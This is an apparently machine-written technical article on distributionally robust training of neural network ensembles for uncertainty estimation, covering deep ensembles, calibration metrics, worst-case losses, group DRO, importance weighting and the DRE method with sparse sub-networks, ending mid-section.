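# Distributionally robust training of neural network ensembles for uncertainty estimation

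## Ensembles, calibration and training for the worst case

A neural network that classifies images gives each possible class a probability, but that probability is often a poor guide to whether the answer is right. A network can put 95% on a wrong class, and this is more likely when the image is unlike anything in the training data. One common remedy is to train several networks and distrust a prediction when their answers differ. In a deep ensemble, the networks have the same architecture but are trained independently from different random seeds, and the average of their probabilities is the prediction.

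Distributionally robust training minimizes the loss under the worst of a range of conditions close to those in the training data, whereas ordinary training minimizes the average loss over the training examples. One such condition might be a mix of patients with a larger share of difficult cases. Some researchers now train ensemble members this way, hoping that disagreement among the members will be a better warning on unfamiliar data than disagreement in a standard ensemble.

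### How a deep ensemble works

The standard recipe comes from Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. At the time the leading approach to uncertainty was the Bayesian neural network, which learns a probability distribution over the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) and is slow to train and awkward to implement. The alternative was very simple. Start M networks from different random weights, train each of them on the whole dataset with the examples in a different random order, and average what comes out:

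$$\bar p(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_m(y\mid x)$$

Here $p_m(y\mid x)$ is the probability that network m gives to class y for input x. The recommended default was five networks, with an optional step that added slightly perturbed "adversarial" inputs to the training data. The networks don't interact, so they can train in parallel, but the total computation is still M times that of one network. On ImageNet, a collection of roughly a million photographs in 1,000 classes, the top prediction was wrong 22.2% of the time with one network and 19.1% with five. Using ten networks lowered the error only slightly further, to 18.7%.

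An older way to make ensemble members differ is to train each one on its own random sample of the training data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried this and got worse results. If you draw N examples with replacement from a set of N, you get only about 63% of the distinct examples, and deep networks usually do better with more data. Distributionally robust training also reduces the weight on part of the data, so it has a similar drawback.

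Networks that differ only in their random seed can be usefully different because the training loss has many separate low points, and different starting weights lead to different ones. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, measured how far apart the resulting predictions are. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes, such as cats and ships) and tested them on SVHN, which contains photographs of house-number digits. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when all predictions coincide, was 0.384 between independently trained networks and 0.153 between snapshots from a single training run. A seed controls both the starting weights and the order of the data. When Fort and colleagues varied the two separately, the starting weights contributed more of the difference.

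### Why disagreement rises on unfamiliar inputs

The usual explanation is that training pushes every member towards the same answers near the training data but constrains them much less far from it. There, the differences left over from their random initialisation show up in the predictions. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on both digits and images of letters. As they added members, the averaged prediction spread over more classes on the letters but stayed concentrated on the digits.

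In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) split an ensemble's uncertainty into the average uncertainty of its members and the variance between them. The variance was higher on shifted data, as earlier work had found. But when they compared familiar and shifted images on which the individual members were equally unsure, the difference in variance was at most a few percentage points or not statistically significant across thirteen ensembles. The variance rose on shifted data because each member was less certain there. Abe and colleagues conclude that a single larger network could provide the same benefit as an ensemble.

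However, their shifted datasets kept the original classes and contained either new photographs of the same kinds of object or the old photographs with blur and fog added. The result therefore does not show what happens with inputs from new classes, such as a letter given to a digit classifier, which most of the work on robust ensembles tests.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty is due to randomness in the data, and more data would not remove it. For example, a smudged digit that could be a 1 or a 7 will stay ambiguous however many digits a network trains on. Epistemic uncertainty is due to the model's lack of knowledge. A digit classifier shown a letter has this kind of uncertainty because it has had no examples of letters, and examples would help. Only epistemic uncertainty gives a reason to collect more data. However, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) point out in their survey,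 *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, that the same variability can count as aleatoric or epistemic depending on the chosen model and input features.

The standard way to separate the two in an ensemble uses entropy, written H, which is zero when all the probability sits on one class and largest when it is spread evenly. The mutual information score is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions:

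$$\mathrm{MI}(x)=H\big[\bar p(y\mid x)\big]-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H\big[p_m(y\mid x)\big]$$

The first term stands for total uncertainty and the second for its aleatoric part, so the difference is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. (The Jensen-Shannon divergence above is the same quantity up to a constant factor.)

With two members and two classes, if both members give 50/50, the averaged prediction and each member's prediction have 1 bit of entropy. The score is 0 because both members predict that the classes are equally likely. If one member gives 100/0 and the other 0/100, the average is still 50/50 with 1 bit of entropy, but each member's prediction has zero entropy, so the score is 1 bit.

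Between these extremes, the score can be low even when members disagree. If one member gives 60/40 and the other 40/60, they favour different classes, but the score is only about 0.03 bits because each member is nearly undecided. Gillis and Trappenberg report this as a known criticism of mutual information, which stays low when members produce diffuse but distinct predictions.

### Calibration and ranking

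An uncertainty estimate can be good in two quite different senses, and papers on robust ensembles report both.

The first is calibration. A network is calibrated if its stated confidence, meaning the probability it gives to its chosen class, matches how often it is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put it this way: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Sort the n test predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin $B_b$, and average the gaps in proportion to bin size:

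$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{|B_b|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_b)-\mathrm{conf}(B_b)\big|$$

Here is an invented case with 100 predictions that fall into two bins.

| Bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 60 | 0.95 | 54 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 40 | 0.65 | 22 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07, so confidence differs from accuracy by seven percentage points on average. Guo and colleagues found that deep networks in 2017 were badly overconfident. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, newer architectures are often better calibrated without correction. They also caution that the ECE depends on the choice of bins.

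The second sense is ranking, which means giving higher uncertainty scores to the inputs that deserve more suspicion. Researchers have no ground truth for the epistemic uncertainty of an image, so they use out-of-distribution (OOD) detection as a proxy. They mix ordinary test images with images from an unfamiliar dataset and measure how well the uncertainty score separates them. They report this as the AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher score than a random familiar one. If two familiar images score 0.1 and 0.4 and two unfamiliar ones score 0.3 and 0.8, the unfamiliar image scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 75%. Random scores would give 50% on average. Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trained a standard deep ensemble of 20 networks on CIFAR-10 and used mutual information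 as the uncertainty score. The AUROC was 94.8% with SVHN as the unfamiliar dataset and 88.9% with ImageNet.

A network can rank its inputs well without being well calibrated, and the reverse is also possible. If the network in the table, which is right 76 times in 100, assigned a confidence of 0.76 to every input, its ECE would drop to zero, but its confidence would no longer distinguish any input from any other. Squaring every confidence of a perfectly calibrated network, so that 0.9 becomes 0.81, preserves the order of the inputs and any AUROC computed from it, but makes the confidences too low. A gain in AUROC is therefore not evidence of a lower ECE.

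*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) explains that temperature scaling, which rescales a network's raw outputs by a single number chosen on held-out data, improves calibration without changing accuracy. This improvement does not automatically carry over to new conditions. Gillis and Trappenberg describe calibration on familiar data as a weak predictor of behaviour under data shift, where a network with corrected confidences can still be confidently wrong.

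### Members that are wrong together

The members of a standard deep ensemble are trained on the same data with the same loss, and differ only in their random seed. If every training photograph of a cow has grass in it, all the networks in an ensemble of five may come to rely on the grass. Shown a cow on a beach, they may then all give the same wrong answer with high confidence. Because they agree, the mutual information score would be close to zero. Adding more seeds is unlikely to help, since each new member learns from the same photographs.

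Something similar happened in the original experiments. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested their digit-trained networks on images of letters, the members agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1. None of the letters belonged to a training class, but the ensemble showed the least uncertainty on those that resembled one.

Wang and colleagues argue more broadly that disagreement between seeds mostly measures how sensitive the result is to the randomness of optimisation, and has little to do with uncertainty about future data. This claim motivates their method, but it seems too strong, because an AUROC of 94.8% means that disagreement between seeds carries a good deal of information about unfamiliar images. A narrower version is easier to defend. Different seeds give different solutions to the same problem, but changing the seed doesn't change the problem's built-in assumption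 that future data will follow the same distribution as the training data.

### Training for the worst case

The assumption enters through the training objective. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the weights θ that minimise the average loss $\mathcal L$ over the N training examples:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(h_\theta(x_n),y_n\big)$$

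where $h_\theta(x_n)$ is the network's prediction for example n and $y_n$ is the correct label. Every example counts equally, which makes sense if future data will have the same composition as past data. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) replaces the single training distribution with an ambiguity set $\mathcal U$, a set of distributions near it, and minimises the worst average loss over that set:

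$$\min_{\theta}\;\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\mathcal{L}(h_\theta(x),y)\big]$$

The inner part finds the distribution Q on which the current network does worst, and the outer part adjusts the weights to improve performance on Q. In practice, Q is usually a reweighting of the training examples. Wang and colleagues, for instance, train their robust ensembles with all the weight on the fraction δ of examples with the highest loss.

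This changes the choice of network in the following hypothetical example. A hospital has two candidate networks and a set of training scans, 90% from an old scanner and 10% from a new one.

| | Loss, old scanner | Loss, new scanner | Average at 90/10 | Average at 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| Network B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.40 |

ERM selects A, since 0.28 is less than 0.32. If the ambiguity set contains every mix in which the new scanner supplies between 10% and 50% of the scans, the worst mix for both networks is 50/50, and DRO selects B. DRO switches from A to B once the set includes mixes in which the new scanner supplies more than one sixth of the scans.

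The effect of DRO depends on how large the ambiguity set is. If the set contains only the training distribution, DRO is the same as ERM. If it is very large, the network uses capacity on data mixes that will never occur. Wang and colleagues call the choice of set subjective because nobody knows the future distribution.

An ensemble avoids the need to choose a single ambiguity set. Each member can have a different one, and so reflect a different assumption about future data. In the example, a member that allows the new scanner a 12% share ends up as network A, and a member that allows 50% ends up as network B. Both do fairly well on scans from the old scanner, so they should mostly agree there, but they should disagree on scans from the new one, where the assumption makes a difference. Wang and colleagues propose this approach, and define epistemic uncertainty as the disagreement between models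 that depart to different degrees from the assumption that training and test data share a distribution.

Reweighting a training set of digits never adds letters to it, so the formula doesn't guarantee more disagreement on entirely new classes. More disagreement also doesn't necessarily improve the ensemble. Greater diversity lowers expected loss if everything else stays fixed, but, as Gillis and Trappenberg observe, methods that increase diversity often change the quality of the members too.

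Mutual information is one way to measure the disagreement in such an ensemble, but several of the robust systems use a credal set instead. A credal set is a convex set of probability distributions, predicted in place of a single distribution. With two classes it is an interval, such as "between 0.5 and 0.8 for cat", and a wider interval means more doubt about the right probability.

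## How a worst-case loss trains a single network

With only two scanners, finding the worst case meant choosing one number, the share of scans from the new machine. Most image datasets don't label the source of each image, so the main robust ensembles instead vary the weight of every training example. Below, "weights" means these example weights, and "parameters" means a network's own adjustable numbers.

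### The average of the highest losses

Write $\ell_n(\theta)$ for the loss on example n. Wang and colleagues set up training as a game in which a learner picks the parameters θ and an adversary picks the weights:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{w}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}w_n\,\ell_n(\theta)\qquad\text{with}\quad w_n\ge 0,\quad \sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n=N,\quad w_n\le\frac{1}{\delta}$$

Ordinary training gives every example a weight of 1. With a worst-case loss, the weights must still sum to N, so the adversary can raise some only by lowering others. Each weight is capped at 1/δ, where δ is between 0 and 1, which stops the adversary from putting all the weight on a single example.

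The adversary isn't a second network, because the inner problem has an exact answer. Suppose example i has a higher loss than example j, the weight on i is below the cap and the weight on j is above zero. Moving a small amount ε of weight from j to i raises the objective by $\varepsilon(\ell_i-\ell_j)/N$, so the original weighting was not the worst one. In the worst case no such pair exists, which means that the highest losses must all carry the full 1/δ before any lower loss carries anything. At 1/δ each, the total of N runs out after δN examples. The worst case is therefore a plain average over $S_\delta$, the fraction δ of examples with the highest loss:

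$$\frac{1}{\delta N}\sum_{n\in S_\delta}\ell_n(\theta)$$

If δN is not a whole number, the example at the cutoff gets the leftover weight. The resulting loss is the top-δ loss, also known as conditional value at risk (CVaR).

Suppose eight examples have an average loss of 1.0. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, is −ln p for each example, where p is the probability the network gives to the labelled class.

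| Loss | p | Weight at δ = 1 | Weight at δ = 1/2 | Weight at δ = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.74 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.45 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2.0 | 0.14 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 4.0 | 0.02 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| **Weighted average loss** | | **1.0** | **1.825** | **3.0** |

To train on this loss, you find the top δ, take an ordinary gradient step on those examples alone, and sort all the examples again. An example that drops out at one step can come back later if its loss is again among the highest.

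The same quantity has a second form, which Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use alongside the weighted one. It replaces the N weights with a single threshold t:

$$\min_{t}\;\Big\{\,t+\frac{1}{\delta N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\max(\ell_n-t,\,0)\Big\}$$

For the eight losses with δ = 1/2, a threshold of t = 0.5 gives 0.5 + (0.3 + 1.5 + 3.5)/4 = 1.825, as before. An example with a loss below t contributes no gradient.

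### Softer weightings and known groups

A hard cap is only one way to limit the adversary. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, let any available structural or statistical information shape the ambiguity set. One common choice is a ball around the training distribution. With $z_n=w_n/N$, so that the weights sum to 1, the ball of radius η contains every weighting for which

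$$D_f(z)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} f(Nz_n)\le\eta$$

Here f is a convex function with f(1) = 0, and $D_f$ is the f-divergence from equal weights. *Distributionally Robust Ensemble of Lottery Tickets Towards Calibrated Sparse Network Training* (Sapkota, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses this ball with a series of increasing radii. At η = 0, only equal weights are allowed, which gives ERM. When η is very large, all the weight can go to the hardest example. The top-δ loss belongs to the same family, with an f that is zero up to 1/δ and infinite beyond.

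Choosing f(t) = t ln t gives the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, and the worst-case weights then have a simple formula. Attach a multiplier λ to the divergence and maximise

$$\sum_n z_n\ell_n-\lambda\sum_n z_n\ln(Nz_n)$$

subject to the weights summing to 1. Setting the derivative to zero makes $\ell_n-\lambda\ln(Nz_n)$ the same for every example, so

$$z_n=\frac{e^{\ell_n/\lambda}}{\sum_m e^{\ell_m/\lambda}}$$

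The weight grows exponentially with the loss, and a smaller λ corresponds to a larger ball. With λ = 2, the eight examples get weights (scaled to sum to 8) of 3.43 for the loss of 4.0, 1.26 for the loss of 2.0, and between 0.49 and 0.69 for the other six. The weighted average is 2.18 and the radius is about 0.32. The easy examples keep roughly half their normal weight, whereas the top-δ loss drops them entirely. However, the weights have no cap, so one extreme loss can dominate the average.

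Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, use prior knowledge to keep implausible mixes out of the ambiguity set. In group DRO, every training example carries a group label, the ambiguity set contains every mixture of the groups, and the worst mixture is always one group on its own:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\mathcal{L}(h_\theta(x),y)\big]$$

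One of their datasets, Waterbirds, consists of photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. Most waterbirds appear on water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A network that relies on the background, as in the example of cows on grass, does well on average but fails on these images.

In practice, group DRO shifts weight toward the worst group gradually. At each step, it multiplies each group's weight by $e^{\nu R_g}$, where $R_g$ is the group's current loss and ν is a step size, and then rescales the weights. Network A in the scanner example had losses of 0.2 on old scans and 1.0 on new ones. Starting from equal weights with ν = 1, one update gives the new scanner 69% of the weight, and a second update at the same losses gives it 83%.

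Wang and colleagues derive their training scheme from group DRO, but the top-δ rule needs no group labels because it forms a new group at each step from the examples the network currently gets most wrong. This makes it usable on almost any dataset, though it doesn't identify what those examples have in common.

### Sorting within a batch

The exact top-δ loss would require computing the loss on all N examples before every step, which is far too slow for a large dataset. Networks normally train on small random batches, so Wang and colleagues apply the rule to each batch separately. They compute the loss of every example in the batch, sort the losses, keep the highest fraction δ, and compute gradients for their average. A batch of 128 leaves 64 examples at δ = 0.5 but only 38 at δ = 0.3, and Wang and colleagues warn that such small selections cause large, unstable updates early in training.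 *Credal Deep Ensembles for Uncertainty Quantification* (Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues, 2024) uses the same sorting step to train the lower end of a probability interval.

The shortcut gives a slightly different objective. With the eight examples shuffled into batches of two, it keeps the higher loss in each batch. If 2.0 and 4.0 land in the same batch, 2.0 drops out and a batch of easy examples contributes a loss in its place. Averaged over all shuffles, the loss is 1.693 for batches of two and 1.785 for batches of four, compared with 1.825 for the full data. The batch-wise value can never be higher than the full-data value, because the choices made in the separate batches combine into a weighting that the full-data adversary could also have picked.

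Levy and colleagues prove that the gap for random batches of size b is at most of order $\ell_{\max}/\sqrt{\delta b}$, where $\ell_{\max}$ is the largest possible loss. Quadrupling the batch halves this bound, and a smaller δ increases it. In their experiments on digits and ImageNet, the gap was negligible even with batches of ten, and methods that use all the data at every step needed 9 to 36 times as many gradient computations as theirs. Those experiments used linear classifiers, and the convergence guarantees assume a convex loss, which deep networks don't have. Still, batches of 128 with δ of at least 0.5 are well inside the range where the gap looked negligible.

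### What happens to confidence

Cross-entropy reaches zero only when the network gives the labelled class a probability of exactly 1, so a network that already classifies every training image correctly can keep lowering its loss by becoming more certain. In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) tracked this process in a ResNet-50, a common image network, trained on CIFAR-10. After epoch 150 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the average loss on test images rose, entirely because of images the network misclassified. The network was growing more confident in its mistakes, and its expected calibration error rose at the same time.

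The top-δ loss seems to counter this because it stops training on examples the network is already confident about. With δ = 1/2 in the table above, examples with p of 0.74 or more would not affect the next step.

Mukhoti and colleagues use a different loss with a similar aim. Focal loss multiplies cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as p grows:

$$\ell_{\text{focal}}=-(1-p)^{\gamma}\ln p$$

The gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

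$$g(p,\gamma)=(1-p)^{\gamma}-\gamma\,p\,(1-p)^{\gamma-1}\ln p$$

With γ = 2, this factor is about 1.22 at p = 0.1, 0.60 at p = 0.5, 0.03 at p = 0.9 and 0.0003 at p = 0.99. Mukhoti and colleagues also show that focal loss is an upper bound on a quantity that rewards high entropy, so minimising it favours more spread-out predictions. Their networks were better calibrated than those trained with cross-entropy.

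However, focal loss depends on an example's own probability, while the top-δ loss depends on its rank. This makes a large difference late in training. If the network gives every training image a probability of about 0.99, focal loss produces almost no gradient, but the top-half loss still gives double weight to the less confident half and pushes those probabilities towards 1. The other half then becomes the less confident one and receives the double weight. The top-half loss can slow the growth of confidence on easy examples, but it doesn't limit how high that confidence eventually gets.

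The top-δ loss has a more direct effect on ambiguous images. Suppose the training data are identical blurred photographs, and annotators labelled 70% of them "cat" and 30% "dog". The network has to give them all the same probability p of being a cat, and ordinary cross-entropy is lowest at the true frequency, p = 0.7. Under the top-half loss (δ = 0.5), the photographs labelled "dog" have the higher loss when p is above 0.5. The selected half then contains all the "dog" photographs (30% of the total) and fewer "cat" photographs (20%), so training pushes p down. When p is below 0.5, the selected half is all "cat" photographs, and training pushes p back up. The network therefore settles at 0.5. It would settle at 0.625 with δ = 0.8, and at about 0.58 with focal loss and γ = 2.

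A loss is proper if predicting the true probabilities minimises it. Neither of these two losses is proper in general, although Mukhoti and colleagues note that the true probabilities do minimise focal loss when every input has one certain label. Pulling predictions towards an even split improves calibration if the network would otherwise be overconfident, and harms it if not. *Dual Focal Loss for Calibration* (2023) treats under-confidence as a major concern with focal loss. Sapkota and colleagues expect networks trained on the hardest examples to be under-confident too, and rely on other members of the ensemble to balance them. A lower calibration error after top-δ training could therefore come from a general loss of confidence rather than from learning anything about shifted data.

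### When the network fits every training example

Reweighting works only if some examples still have a substantial loss. Modern networks often have enough parameters to fit every training example, and if the loss is zero on every example, it is zero under every weighting. Sagawa and colleagues point out that a network with zero training loss is optimal for both ERM and DRO.

They tested this on three datasets, Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, and measured accuracy on the group where each network did worst. In CelebA, the task is to recognise hair colour, and the rare group is blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to tell whether one sentence follows from another. Regularisation here means anything that keeps the network from fitting the training data too closely. An L2 penalty discourages large parameters, and early stopping ends training before the network fits the data perfectly.

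| Worst-group test accuracy (%) | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, DRO | MultiNLI, ERM | MultiNLI, DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong L2 penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 | – | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

Under standard training, group DRO made almost no difference on CelebA and MultiNLI but gained 17 points on Waterbirds, although Sagawa and colleagues describe the result as no improvement. With a strong penalty or early stopping, DRO did far better than ERM in every comparison, partly because regularisation made ERM worse on the rare group. When each method is given its best setting, DRO still has a large advantage, scoring 86.0 against ERM's 60.0 on Waterbirds, 88.3 against 41.1 on CelebA and 77.7 against 66.0 on MultiNLI. With early stopping, DRO's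 average accuracy was at most about three points lower than ERM's.

The effect of fixed weights fades in a similar way. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10 and weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many images the network classified as dogs, but after 1,000 epochs they had no clear effect. An L2 penalty and batch normalisation (which rescales the signals between layers) each restored some of the effect, but dropout (which randomly switches off units during training) did not.

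The form of the loss helps to explain the fading. Once an example is on the right side of the decision boundary, its cross-entropy loss is roughly $e^{-m}$, where the margin m is the gap between the network's raw score for the correct class and its score for the other. Multiplying the loss by 4 therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by ln 4, or about 1.4. This matters when margins are around 2, but hardly at all once continued training has pushed them to 50. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later gave a similar formal account in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) adds that the weights can still matter over a limited number of steps, by affecting the margin and the balance between training and target data.

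In a comparison relevant to ensembles, Byrd and Lipton also tested 17 versions of the cat-and-dog network with different class weights. On average, 82% of them agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of networks that had the same class weights but different random seeds. On images from the eight other CIFAR-10 classes, which neither kind of network had seen, the figures were 74% and 71%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because each weighted version was a majority vote over nine seeds, which smooths out differences. Still, it provides no evidence that changing the class weights produces more disagreement than changing the seed.

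*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extends the argument from fixed weights to weights that change at every step, as they can in DRO. The simplest case is a linear model with more parameters than training examples and a squared loss. The gradient for each example is a multiple of that example's input vector, and the weight changes only the size of the multiple. The parameters can therefore move only within the space spanned by the N training inputs, however the weights vary. If those inputs are linearly independent, exactly one point in that space fits all N labels, so any training run that reaches zero loss must end there. Zhai and colleagues checked this with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, and found that ERM, fixed weighting and group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

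They prove that, for very wide fully connected networks, the gap between the outputs of a reweighted network and an ERM network with the same starting parameters shrinks towards zero on any test input as the width grows. The proof assumes a squared loss, a small learning rate, unlimited training time and example weights that converge to positive values. With an L2 penalty, the gap is at most of order √ε when the final training loss is below ε, so the penalty can change the outcome much only if it noticeably worsens the fit to the training data.

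This argument also covers top-δ training of a linear model with squared loss, because it doesn't depend on the weights. For classification, however, all of Zhai and colleagues' theorems require every example's weight to stay above zero, and top-δ selection sets many weights to zero at each step. Exponential weights with a fixed λ do meet this condition, and they become equal again as the losses vanish. Byrd and Lipton found that permanently removing examples of one class changed predictions even though down-weighting them did not. Top-δ training falls between the two, since it removes examples but brings them back when their loss rises.

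There are other reasons why these results don't prove that robust ensembles can't work. Real networks have finite width, and they train for a limited time with some regularisation. Byrd and Lipton's ResNets with batch normalisation still showed an effect of weighting after 1,000 epochs. The theory for classification also covers only where the decision boundary ends up. A robust loss could change how confident the network is when training stops, without moving the boundary much.

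The value of δ alone doesn't determine how robust a network is, because the same δ can have a large effect or almost none, depending on the L2 penalty and the number of epochs. Zhai and colleagues add that early stopping has helped on some easy tasks, but that these methods still did not significantly beat ERM in large comparisons on real applications.

### What a high loss can mean

The argument that top-δ training prepares a network for shifted data depends on the highest losses belonging to rare groups. Wang and colleagues argue that these examples may come from minorities in the training data, so giving them extra weight imitates future data in which the minority is larger. A waterbird on land is a good example. The network gets it wrong because the training data contains few such images, and training on it more teaches the network to rely on the bird's features.

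An ambiguous image can have the same loss. If a blurred photograph could equally be a cat or a dog, the best possible prediction is 50/50, which gives a loss of 0.69 whichever label the annotator chose. On a dataset where most images are easy, that loss is high enough to keep the image near the top of the ranking. The network learns nothing new from repeating it, although, as in the 70/30 example, the repetition can flatten its predictions for similar images. Top-δ selection therefore mixes examples with high epistemic uncertainty and examples with high aleatoric uncertainty.

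Wrong labels are worse, because the network can lower the loss on them only by learning something false. If a clear photograph of a cat is labeled "dog" and the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.02, the loss is 3.9. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong and all of those examples have high losses. At δ = 1/2 they make up 20% of the examples used for training, and at δ = 1/4 they make up 40%. Sapkota and colleagues saw a related failure when they tried AdaBoost, an older method that trains each new model mainly on the errors of earlier ones. The later networks were trained mostly on a few very difficult examples, probably outliers or noise, and learned poorly.

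Wang and colleagues reply that selection should favour rare groups over wrong labels, because rare groups have consistently high losses while wrongly labelled examples have losses that vary erratically from one epoch to the next. Top-δ training still helped in their experiment with deliberately corrupted labels. But their explanation is doubtful for the cat labelled "dog", whose loss should stay high in every epoch until the network memorises the mistake. Group DRO, which needs the groups to be labelled in advance, is less exposed to this problem because it averages the loss over a whole group, so one wrong label among 56 waterbirds changes the average only a little.

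## Sparse sub-networks trained on progressively harder data

In 2023, Sapkota and colleagues trained a small ensemble with exponential example weights to form the Distributionally Robust Ensemble (DRE). Its members are sparse sub-networks, which keep only a few per cent of the connections in a full, or dense, network. They planned to train the first member on the data as it stands and put more emphasis on difficult examples in each later one. The later members would be less confident, and averaging them with an overconfident first member would bring the ensemble's confidence closer to its accuracy.

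### Picking connections from a random network

*Lottery Tickets Are Not Deployment Tickets* (2026) recounts Frankle and Carbin's 2019 proposal that dense networks often contain "lottery tickets", sparse sub-networks that reach comparable accuracy when trained on their own. Finding one usually means training the dense network first and then removing connections over several rounds, which takes a lot of computation.

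DRE uses Edge-Popup, a method that takes less computation. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues, 2020) introduced it. Edge-Popup freezes the parameters at their random starting values, gives every connection a score, and keeps only the highest-scoring connections in each layer. After each batch, gradient descent adjusts all the scores, including those of unused connections, so an unused connection can come back if its score rises.

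Suppose a neuron has four incoming connections with random parameters 0.5, −1.2, 0.8 and −0.3, and their scores are 0.9, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4. Keeping the two with the highest scores leaves the first and third. If an update raises the second score to 0.7, the second connection replaces the third, and the neuron now uses 0.5 and −1.2, though none of the parameters has changed.

Ramanujan and colleagues used Edge-Popup to find a sub-network inside a Wide ResNet-50 with random weights that was smaller than a trained ResNet-34 and matched its performance on ImageNet. *Ex uno plures* (2021) also used Edge-Popup for ensembles before DRE, by splitting one trained network into several sub-networks.

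The outcome of Edge-Popup can depend heavily on the initial scores and on how many connections each layer keeps. *Double-Scoring* (2026) reports that performance differs dramatically between layer densities, and that some initial scores seem unlikely to produce a good sub-network at any density. Two runs can therefore differ substantially even with the same training loss.

### Three members, three ambiguity sets

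In the main experiments, DRE has three sub-networks, each keeping 3% or 5% of the connections, for a total density of 9% or 15%. Each sub-network has its own f-divergence ball, and Sapkota and colleagues describe the radius η as growing from one sub-network to the next.

Their diagram of the method labels the three members as learning from the easiest, moderate and most difficult samples. The first label is misleading because the first member, with η at zero, is an ordinary ERM network trained on easy and hard examples alike. No radius would put extra weight on easy examples, since the adversary can raise the expected loss only by moving weight towards examples with higher losses.

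The earlier AdaBoost version failed because the first sub-network fitted nearly all the training data. It made errors on only a few unusual images, and those errors set the example weights for the next sub-network.

In DRE, the weights depend on the member's own current losses. A random network does about equally badly on every image, so the weights start out nearly equal, and the emphasis on difficult images develops only as the member learns the rest. On CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, the AdaBoost ensemble's clearest failure was in calibration. Its ECE was 22.96%, compared with 14.62% for a single Edge-Popup network (both with ResNet101, a deeper relative of ResNet-50). Its accuracy was similar to that of the other methods, at 75.15% against 75.05% for the single network and 74.68% for DRE.

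A standard deep ensemble averages its members' probabilities, but DRE averages their logits, the raw scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities. This gives very confident members more influence. Suppose there are two classes and the first member gives class A a probability of 0.99, while the other two give it 0.2. The average probability is 0.46, which favours class B. The logits are 4.60, −1.39 and −1.39, and their average of 0.61 corresponds to a probability of 0.65 for class A. If the correct class is B, the ensemble is still wrong, but less confident than the first member.

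### How strong the reweighting was

In practice, Sapkota and colleagues choose λ for each member instead of setting η directly, and use the exponential weights derived earlier, which are proportional to $e^{\ell/\lambda}$. Their appendix gives the following values. The last two columns are calculated from these values and show how much more weight an example with a loss of 5 receives than one with a loss of 0. A loss of 5 means the network has given the labelled class a probability of only 0.7%.

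| Dataset | λ, member 1 | λ, member 2 | λ, member 3 | Extra weight, member 2 | Extra weight, member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ∞ | 10 | 500 | 65% | 1% |
| CIFAR-100 | ∞ | 50 | 500 | 11% | 1% |
| TinyImageNet | ∞ | 100 | 1,000,000 | 5% | 0.0005% |

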